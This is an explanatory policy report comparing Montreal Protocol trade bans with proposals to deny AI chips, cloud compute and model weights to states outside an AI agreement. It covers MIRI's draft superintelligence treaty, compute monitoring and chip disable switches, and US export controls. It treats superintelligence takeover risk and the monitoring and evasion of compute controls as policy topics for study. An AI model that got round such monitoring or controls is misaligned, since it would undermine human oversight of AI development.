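# Restricting trade in AI chips, computing power and models with states outside an AI agreement

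## How treaties restrict trade with outsiders, and what an AI agreement would restrict

Some treaties require the states that join them (parties) to stop trading certain things with states that don't (non-parties). The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Several proposals for an international AI agreement would restrict trade in advanced chips, rented computing power and trained models in the same way. No AI agreement with such clauses is in force, and the US-China dialogue of 2026 has not produced one. Shivam Kumar points out in *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that no international institution oversees AI computing power. Existing restrictions come from national law, mostly that of the United States.

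The case for restricting trade with outsiders starts from a weakness in any voluntary agreement. Suppose thirty states agree not to train AI models above a certain size because they think the largest models are dangerous. If they are right, a thirty-first state can free-ride, becoming safer without accepting the limit itself. It may also gain money and staff, because developers who can no longer do their work at home can move it there. Economists call this shift abroad leakage, and it can bring back the danger that the thirty states meant to avoid.

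The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains why free-riding is hard to fix. No third party can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, and a state that has joined can give notice and leave. Penalties for breaking the rules therefore achieve little unless states also lose something by staying out. Barrett thinks it is harder to get states to join and stay than to get them to comply. The most a party can gain by cheating is roughly what it would gain by behaving like an outsider, so a threat big enough to keep states in should also be big enough to make them comply.

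### The trade clauses of the Montreal Protocol

The Protocol caps how much of each listed chemical a party may produce and consume, and Article 4 governs the parties' trade with non-parties. The current version of *Article 4*, published by the treaty's secretariat at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), contains two main bans. Both cover the chemicals in Annex A, the original list of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and halons (used in fire extinguishers). Each party has had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties since 1 January 1990 and exports of them to non-parties since 1 January 1993.

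The export rules were at first weaker than this. Under the 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 4*, only developing countries on a slower phase-out schedule had to stop exporting to outsiders in 1993. Industrialised parties could still export, but with an accounting penalty. The Protocol defines a party's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, the original Article 3, as the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989) printed it, stopped parties from subtracting exports to non-parties. A factory that shipped 100 tonnes to an outsider therefore used up 100 tonnes of its country's allowance.

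Article 4 also reaches products that contain the chemicals. The parties adopted a list of these, Annex D, in Nairobi in June 1991. It took effect on 27 May 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *New Annex to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), and parties that had not objected then had a year to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties. The list in UNEP's *Annex D* includes vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, freezers, non-medical aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. An outsider that went on making CFCs would thus lose foreign buyers for its refrigerators as well as for the CFCs. (A further clause, on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, never led to a ban.)

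The duty is weaker for technology. Parties undertake to "discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for producing or using the chemicals. They also must not offer new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports of plants and equipment that would help a non-party produce them. Technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals is exempt from both rules. These rules do not flatly forbid a private firm from selling a CFC plant to a non-party, so long as no public money supports the sale.

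Under a definition near the end of the article, a state counts as a non-party with respect to any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, even if it joined the treaty years ago. The trade bans therefore gave existing members a reason to accept each new group of chemicals the parties added. The bans on imports and exports of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a later group, date from 1 January 2004.

### Deterring outsiders and stopping leakage

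These bans have two effects. They make staying out less attractive, because an outsider loses both a source of supply and a market. They also stop production from moving to outsiders, known as leakage, because a factory that relocates can no longer sell back to the parties. In a second article, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) treats these as separate purposes that call for different designs. A measure against leakage has to match outsiders' cost advantage, which can take a lot of calculation. A deterrent can be blunt, and ideally it is never carried out. By Barrett's account, the threat of restrictions was enough in the case of ozone, and the parties never had to impose them.

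Threats to cut off trade are often not credible, since the state that carries them out loses business too. Barrett attributes governments' belief in this one to leakage. A party that had closed its own CFC plants stood to gain from the ban, because without it the same production would reopen abroad and undo the benefit of closing them. Leakage makes it nearly pointless for one country to cut production alone, but it gave the parties as a group a selfish reason to carry out the threat. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties signalled that they would restrict trade, and Barrett reports that this worked as well.

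An outsider loses almost nothing when five small states ban trade with it, but a great deal when most of the world's economies do. Barrett compares the choice to join under such sanctions to a coordination game, in which each state prefers to join once enough others have. For an AI agreement, whether enough states had joined would depend less on their number than on whether they included the states that make the chips.

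It is harder to say how much of the Protocol's success was due to the trade clauses. A book on the clauses published by Routledge concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories and limiting ozone depletion. But the negotiators had other advantages. Barrett notes that ozone loss harms every country, that substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and that the companies making CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. From 1990, rich countries also paid developing countries' compliance costs, and had given $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks these payments helped make the threat of trade restrictions fair, since some of the threatened countries had little stake in the problem.

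An AI agreement would probably not start from so favourable a position. Governments disagree about how dangerous large models are, and a chip maker that gives up a market has no obvious safer product to sell there instead. But the argument about leakage does seem to apply to AI as well. If parties stop large training runs at home but keep selling chips to states outside the agreement, they can expect the training runs to move there.

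### What would take the place of the chemicals

Drafters of an AI agreement would first have to decide what to restrict. Developers train and run AI models with computing power, or compute, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Most compute comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the purpose, such as Nvidia's H100. A developer can buy these chips or rent remote access to them in a provider's data centre (cloud compute). Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them on their own servers and let users query the model over a network (hosted models).

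| Item | What crosses the border | Place in trade law | Can the supplier cut it off later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and chip-making equipment | A physical object | Goods | Only new deliveries, parts and servicing |
| Cloud compute | Data going in, results coming out | Most naturally a service | Yes, by closing the account |
| Hosted model | Questions and answers | Most naturally a service | Yes, by closing the account |
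| Model weights | A file | Unsettled | No, once someone has a copy |

The third column matters because the World Trade Organization (WTO) has separate agreements for goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and for services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATT's main duties cover all products. Under GATS, a government owes foreign suppliers market access and equal treatment only in the sectors it chose to list, and many governments drew up their lists in the 1990s, before anyone rented AI chips. According to Jha (2026), if electronic transmissions are goods, a state may not tax foreign digital products differently from domestic ones, but if they are services, it has much more freedom.

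*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* describes the classification of AI as unresolved and calls it a strategic choice, because it decides which rules apply. WTO members had the same difficulty with their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026), the moratorium has expired, and questions about its scope and definitions are still open.

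A policy of "no AI inputs for non-parties" would therefore need a different legal defence for each item. A ban on chip exports to outsiders looks like discrimination between trading partners, which GATT generally forbids. Aaronson (2025) raises this problem about existing chip export controls in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*. Barrett thought it "pretty obvious" that the ozone bans broke the same principle, although no country had complained to the WTO by the time he wrote. The most likely defence is GATT's exception for national security. As Kumar explains in the essay for Völkerrechtsblog, a WTO panel has held that governments are not the sole judges of when that exception applies, but it left them wide discretion, and no panel has yet ruled on AI chips. The WTO's appeal body is also defunct, so a legal challenge looks like a smaller obstacle than the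 practical ones.

Those practical obstacles arise because the text of Article 4 was written for physical shipments, and the table in Annex D has a column for customs codes. When a company in a non-party state rents chips in a party's data centre, no chip crosses a border, so customs officers cannot block the transaction. The United States had the same problem. Its chip controls date from October 2022, but in 2025 the congressman Michael Lawler was still complaining that they did not cover remote access, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The US government did not issue a rule to bring remote access into line with the chip controls until November 2026.

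Model weights fit the ozone text even less well. The Protocol's formula subtracts exports from consumption because CFCs that leave a country can no longer be used there. A developer who sends weights abroad still has them, and the recipient can copy them again almost for free. A ban on exporting weights can therefore work only before the first copy gets out. Chips fall between CFCs and weights. A refrigerator plant needs fresh CFCs every month, so an embargo affects it quickly, whereas a data centre full of chips keeps working for years after the last delivery.

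An AI agreement would also need a different emphasis from Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. In 1987, the article's strictest and earliest duty was a ban on imports from outsiders, while its mildest was to "discourage" exports of technology to them. Few states can make advanced AI chips, so most outsiders would be buyers, and limits on exports would matter more than limits on imports. An outsider with its own chip factories could eventually do without the parties' chips, so an AI version of Article 4 would need its strictest language for exports of chip-making equipment.

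### Licences and the measurement of chips

Governments that control chips today mostly do it by licence. Under an export control, a seller may not send a listed item to certain places, buyers or uses without an export licence, which is the government's permission for that export. Officials may review applications under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse by default, or case by case, which means they weigh each application on its merits. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Sellers still needed a licence after the change, but their chance of getting one was different.

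Licences can also carry conditions. Those BIS set out in the Federal Register for exports to China limit a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States for use there. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep barred entities from using the chips remotely. Article 4 has no equivalent conditions. Its trade bans leave national officials no discretion, and only the parties together can exempt an outsider that already keeps to the treaty's limits. Licensing would make an AI agreement more flexible, but it would also let each government decide how strict to be.

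Officials also need a test for which chips to control. US rules rely on total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows, summed over all the processing units on a chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and training a neural network consists mostly of this step. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that. If a chip handles several lengths,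 the highest result counts.

For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, with an asterisk. The figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, and a footnote in an early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) puts the speeds without it at half. The US rule counts only the figure without the shortcut, about 989 trillion. Since the manufacturer has already counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations, the 2 in the formula is taken care of:

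989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit figures give the same answer (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The main control threshold is 4,800, so the H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold. A second threshold covers smaller chips that have a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets it if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Without such a rule, a buyer could assemble the same compute from a larger number of small chips.

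The ozone treaty has a similar unit. Parties multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential so that they can add different chemicals together. But chips get faster every year, while a chemical's potential doesn't change, so a fixed TPP threshold would gradually cover more ordinary hardware. BIS planned for a similar problem in a neighbouring provision of the 2025 rule, which let chip factories treat certain chips as uncontrolled if they had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Parties to an AI agreement would have to update their thresholds together, as the Montreal parties did. Barrett counts seven adjustments and amendments in that treaty's first eleven years.

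## A draft superintelligence treaty that denies chips to non-parties

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a model agreement that would deny AI chips to every state outside it. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) compare a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. In their view, one successful project anywhere would defeat the whole agreement. Outsiders therefore matter more than they did in protecting the ozone layer, since a few countries that kept making CFCs would only have slowed its recovery.

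An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared the same year on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both versions have fifteen articles and nearly identical trade clauses, but they put different states in charge. The earlier one creates an international agency under a fifteen-state council, which decides most matters by majority vote. The November draft's council starts with two members, the United States and China. It can add members later and acts only by consensus. A technical body tracks chips and approves transfers, and either council member can veto its decisions. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the two-country council and the same thresholds.

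### What the parties would give up

The draft sets a low limit on training, banning parties from any run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to report the code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have its own limit of 10²³ operations, since anyone can already download the weights of many of them.

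Companies could still run existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But parties would also have to stop much research, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft doesn't require monitoring of runs that small.

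The limit on hardware follows from the limit on training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues assume that an unmonitored cluster of 16 works with 8-bit numbers and reaches half its peak speed:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate the cluster would pass 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, which is too slow to be much use to a cheat. One reader objected that a limit of 16 was too strict. The reader calculated that such a cluster would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and argued that a limit of 64 would be safe enough. One of the drafters replied that they had chosen the cluster size to fit their own cap of 10²⁴, which is 500 times lower than those training runs. So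 the dispute is about how large a model has to be before it is dangerous. The drafters admit that nobody knows, and say they set the cap low for that reason.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

Each party would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. Under an appendix to the draft, clusters of more than 10,000 H100s would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. The two timetables conflict on the smallest clusters, and what the drafters say about the difficulty supports the two-year deadline.

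Large data centres are hard to hide. The chips alone in a cluster of 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of this size, but that finding those with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. For these smaller sites, officials would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and sting operations. Sales records also have gaps, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

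Owners would keep their chips, and big data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements to help them check continuously that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model across many chips takes much more communication than running a finished one. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

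Scher and colleagues chose to keep the world's AI chips rather than destroy them, although destroying them would give more protection. If no chips or chip factories existed, a state that decided to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to get the hardware, which would give others time to intervene. They judged that the benefits of existing AI were worth having less warning. Their trade rules depend on this choice, since a treaty that destroyed all the chips would have none to offer new members.

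### Who could buy chips and the machines that make them

Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It denies non-parties access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, so the ban on ownership depends on what the parties do. Article VI sets out what they may sell and to whom.

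| Item | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the council must agree unanimously | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with the technical body's permission, and with tracking |

The bottom row covers many chips that have little to do with AI. The draft counts a chip as advanced if its maker used a 28-nanometre process or anything newer, a definition that includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. An outside state would need permission to import these chips. The draft contains no test for granting it, so the technical body could approve the sales routinely or use them as leverage.

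A chip sale between parties would normally go ahead after two weeks' notice, and inspectors could watch the transfer. The technical body must approve each transfer and either council member can veto its decisions, so the United States and China could each block the other's companies from selling to a third country. Smaller parties would depend on two rivals for their supply. Under the earlier text, other council members could outvote either government.

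Sales of chip-making equipment get no presumption of approval, even between parties. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for much longer. They are especially worried about a state that joins, builds its own supply chain with equipment from other parties, and then withdraws. It could then make chips indefinitely and would have little to fear from an embargo. The council must therefore weigh the risk that the buyer will withdraw or divert the equipment, and both council members must agree to the sale.

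A state could try the same thing with chips by joining, buying as many as it can and then leaving. The draft addresses this differently, by letting the council cap the world's annual production of AI chips at roughly what parties need to replace old ones and expand modestly, so that nobody can build up a large surplus. The cap would also raise prices for everyone and give the two council members a good deal of power over an industry in which their own companies compete.

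The ozone treaty's first ban was on imports from non-parties. Article VI has no such ban, but MIRI suggested one in a later post about states that stay out. Parties would refuse AI services developed in non-party countries, whose companies could otherwise undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring. This would protect the parties' own firms and deprive non-parties of customers, much as the ban on foreign refrigerators did.

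### What an outside state would face

One of the drafters has said, roughly, that a state can join and get chips to run existing AI models, or stay out and either go without chips or risk having the parties disrupt its AI work. The commentary on Article VI presents this as a benefit of membership, because members can make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". MIRI adds more conventional inducements, including access to the parties' computing clusters for socially useful work, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries.

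The draft would still let non-parties rent chips over a network. It allows this because the chips would sit in monitored facilities, where a foreign customer could not use them for a prohibited training run. In Barrett's terms, the rule deals with leakage but gives up some deterrence, because a country that only wants to run AI models for its hospitals and businesses could stay out, rent what it needs and avoid the inspections. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions, as a possible further step, banning non-parties from renting chips and using hosted models. Without that step, the chip ban would mainly hurt states that want their own data centres.

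The parties would put far more pressure on a state they suspected of trying to build superintelligence. Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must have credible evidence, keep the action proportionate, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat is gone. The other parties agree not to retaliate. Abecassis, one of the drafters, has since described the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

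Training a model that falls short of superintelligence could be enough to trigger such action. Under Article II, parties must assume that any unauthorised training beyond the draft's limits is aimed at superintelligence, and Article XII covers non-parties. Read literally, the two articles would let a party act against an outsider for training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The council reviews each action, but a party may strike before the review. Montreal's parties never threatened anything beyond lost trade, and the drafters acknowledge the difference. Similar treaties often leave the threat of force unsaid, but the drafters wrote it down because they consider it so central to deterrence.

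### Would enough leaders be afraid?

All of this requires governments to be much more frightened of superintelligence than they have been. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It also proposes a gradual route, in which the two governments would first promise jointly not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs, and test verification methods together before accepting any limits. A treaty could plausibly come about this way, but this gives no reason to expect one soon.

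The drafters also list their plan's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers, although the drafters think an unrestrained race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A government that put the chance at 0.1% would see mainly the drawbacks, and its promise to give up chip sales for decades would not be very believable.

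Critics have concentrated on the politics. One called the idea of regulating states that had not signed "absolutely wild", and asked why the United States would join an agreement proposed by China when it could accuse China of trying to slow the United States down. The same critic recalled that after the Second World War the Soviet Union rejected even an American offer to give up nuclear weapons to UN control. One of the drafters answered that the agreement is meant for a world in which at least some leaders are already very worried, and refusing to sign would not look attractive. That is a fair answer for states that join after many others have, but it does little to explain why the first two would join.

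Other critics share the fear but would rather let AI development continue slowly under supervision. They argue that safety researchers need capable models both to study and to use as assistants, so a long halt would hold back the research that is supposed to end the halt. One of these critics also reported that similar agreements often broke down in war games. In reply to the first point, the drafters say nobody should be confident that early, powerful models could be trusted to do safety research or could do it quickly.

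### If a large producer stayed out

Scher and colleagues say that any workable agreement needs the United States and China. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI also names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary members because of their place in the chip supply chain.

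If China stayed out, the parties could still deny it foreign chips and equipment, but it would have its own factories and a strong reason to expand them. If the United States stayed out, the embargo would lack the country whose companies design most of the chips. Denying chips could therefore persuade third countries to join, but the United States and China would need another reason, presumably the fear that either might otherwise build superintelligence first and lose control of it.

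Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be hard to fit into the treaty. China claims the island as its own territory, would sit on the council, and could hardly accept Taiwan as a separate party. The draft's trade clauses apply to any company "outside a Party State", and the two governments disagree about whether Taiwan is inside one. Scher and colleagues suggest following the practice for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. For AI, parties would also have to agree in advance to treat Taiwan as a member for trade purposes. Otherwise their ban on selling chip-making equipment to outsiders would apply to the factories that make most AI chips.

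Outsiders would also own some chips already. MIRI expects this problem to shrink as the chips break down or become obsolete, but that would take a few years, during which the outsiders' researchers could find ways to train the same model with fewer chips. The draft forbids parties and their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting prohibited research anywhere, and MIRI suggests discouraging researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to non-party states. The trade clauses cannot stop scientists in those states from discovering better algorithms themselves. MIRI concedes that such algorithms could in the extreme cancel out the parties' advantage in chips, though it thinks a state with little hardware would need many years to get that far.

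Existing models pose a more immediate problem. The drafters focused on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once there were models that could, governments would also have to control how models are run, which is harder to monitor than training. Models have improved a great deal since then. If the drafters' judgement no longer holds, letting outsiders rent chips to run existing models concedes more than they intended.

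### Withdrawal

Any party could leave with twelve months' notice. During those months it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, by sending them to a place the council approves or letting inspectors disable them. After leaving, it would face the same threat of force as any other outsider. On paper, this removes the advantage of joining to stock up on chips, since a state that followed the withdrawal rules would leave without that hardware. These terms are much harsher than those of the ozone treaty, under which a state that withdrew would have lost trade but kept its factories.

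A state that meant to build superintelligence would have no reason to withdraw formally, since it could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. By the drafters' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. It would finish a run a thousand times larger in about 117 days, well within the twelve-month notice period. A trade embargo would be useless over such a short period, so the other parties would have to act quickly, using sabotage or force.

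Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons in spite of UN sanctions. They mention several stronger safeguards, all of which the draft leaves optional. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission, or parties could put important data centres in third countries. Each safeguard would make the treaty harder to escape, but governments would also be more reluctant to join because they would be giving a rival the means to shut down part of their economy. When a critic called the withdrawal terms underdeveloped, one of the drafters admitted to having little confidence in the details.

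The terms are weakest against the two council members, the United States and China. Under the November draft, a challenge inspection (a search of a suspicious site at short notice) needs the agreement of the whole council, so either country could block a search on its own territory. The earlier text required only a majority. Each country would depend on its own intelligence services to catch the other breaking the treaty, and the last resort would then be an attack on a nuclear power.

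In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a looser agreement that has a similar trade clause but relies more on controls built into the chips. Signatories would use export controls to restrict outsiders' access to high-end hardware, and would get technical support with their own AI systems. The agreement would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would also cap how fast a model may run. The United States would first ask companies to pause training above the cap, and warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to do the same. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working, so if a state withdrew from the agreement, a supplier could disable chips it had already delivered. Aguirre believes that existing chips have the features needed for a first version of this.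 Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government, and expect a reliable version to take two to five years to develop. Aguirre concedes that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make his caps harder to maintain.

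## US chip controls on China: which states must cooperate for a ban to work

The draft treaties depend on a few states being able to keep chips from everyone else. The United States has been trying to keep them from China since October 2022. China cannot end these controls by joining an agreement, as it could with a treaty's trade clause, but they show which other governments the United States has needed and how much those governments have been willing to cooperate.

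### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced licence requirements for exporting advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips to China. The equipment rule was meant to stop Chinese factories from replacing the chips that Chinese buyers could no longer freely import. Officials would by default refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and would judge foreign-owned factories in China case by case. (The nanometre figure is a rough label for how finely a factory prints its circuits, and smaller is more advanced.) Americans also needed a licence to help factories in China make these processors.

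The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips above a set speed, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. In October 2023, BIS dropped the speed test and added the density threshold for smaller chips. It also extended the chip licence requirement beyond China to three groups of states, including all those under a US arms embargo, to make it harder for buyers to order through third countries. A companion rule extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China, but the equipment controls have changed little since December 2024.

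### Where production is concentrated

Making an AI chip involves several countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC uses lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and other machines to deposit and etch thin layers of material. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data.

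| Stage | Leading states and companies | How far China has got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, AMD) | Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which dates from 2022 |
| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC, the leading Chinese factory owner, fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Lithography | Netherlands (ASML), with Japan (Nikon, Canon) for older types | Probably no advanced machines of its own until after 2030 |
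| Other equipment, and materials | Japan (Tokyo Electron), United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) | At or near the level it needs in etching and deposition, but short of volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), with the United States (Micron) | About two generations behind |

The assessments of China's etching and deposition come from ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and the others come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Lithography is the most concentrated step, as only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Chip design is less concentrated. The research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market, though their share of computing power is much smaller because each chip is weaker.

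A coalition can stop an outsider from making advanced chips by controlling one stage of production, if every producer at that stage refuses to sell and the outsider cannot replace them. Lithography is the obvious stage to choose, because very few companies would have to refuse and China is furthest from replacing them. Etching would be a poor choice, because Chinese toolmakers could fill much of the gap. But when a ban depends on so few states, any one of them can undermine it by refusing to take part. Even a country as small as the Netherlands could do this, since no equipment ban can work well without it.

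Equipment bans are also slow to take effect, because machines already in Chinese factories keep working as long as someone maintains them. A coalition that wants quick results has to control finished chips as well, which requires cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea.

### How one state can reach goods made abroad

The United States used its foreign direct product rule to control chip sales without waiting for Taiwan or South Korea to pass their own laws. The rule applies US export controls to some goods made abroad by foreign companies. Suppose a Chinese company orders AI chips from TSMC in Taiwan. The chips never enter the United States, but TSMC makes them with American tools and software, so it needs a licence from BIS if they are on the control list. If TSMC ignored the rule, it could be fined and lose access to the American tools.

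The rule covers only certain types of product going to certain destinations or buyers, not everything made with American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote versions for AI chips and supercomputers in 2022. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more, for chip-making equipment, because Chinese factories had kept buying machines from outside the United States. These cover a foreign machine even if its only American connection is that it contains a chip from a factory with American tools. BIS judged such tools so common that exporters should presume any chip meets this test. Almost any relevant machine containing a chip could therefore fall under US law when sold to certain blacklisted Chinese companies. The same regulation put new controls on high-bandwidth memory.

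The Bureau of Industry and Security then exempted most allies from the equipment rules. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 states, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. Under one of the two new rules, an unlisted state can free its exporters from the US licence requirement by adopting equivalent controls. The Montreal Protocol has a similar provision for non-parties that already comply with its limits.

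The United States claimed the power to control ASML's machines, yet it spent years asking the Dutch government to control them. One reason is that Dutch officials can inspect ASML's records and stop a shipment at the border, while American officials mostly depend on the company to obey. Another is that the US rule gives foreign companies a reason to remove American technology from their products, which would gradually weaken the rule.

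The third reason is political. ChinaTalk gives the example of 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the chip dispute is milder, partly because the Netherlands and Japan have already tolerated American use of the rule against smuggling in other countries.

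### What Japan and the Netherlands agreed to

Japan and the Netherlands both introduced controls in 2023. Japan's trade ministry published an amendment on 31 March that required a licence to export advanced chip-making equipment, as the lawyers Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang explain. The amendment took effect in July. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. From September 2023 it also required licences for the more advanced of ASML's immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and a year later it added two older models. Immersion machines matter because a factory can print a layer in several passes to make finer circuits than the machine was designed for, which is how SMIC makes its best chips.

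Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government went as far as the United States. The largest remaining difference is in servicing. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service their machines there, including models they can no longer sell to those factories. ChinaTalk describes servicing as constant work, with engineers stationed at the factories to calibrate machines and replace parts.

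The two sides also disagree about the purpose of export controls. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions with the government's answers, gives the Dutch position as of May. Dutch and European rules are neutral between countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and "export control is not an export ban". An AI agreement that barred sales to all non-parties would conflict with all three principles. The Dutch government would probably need a new legal basis to impose such a ban, even if it strongly supported the agreement.

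### The dispute over the MATCH Act

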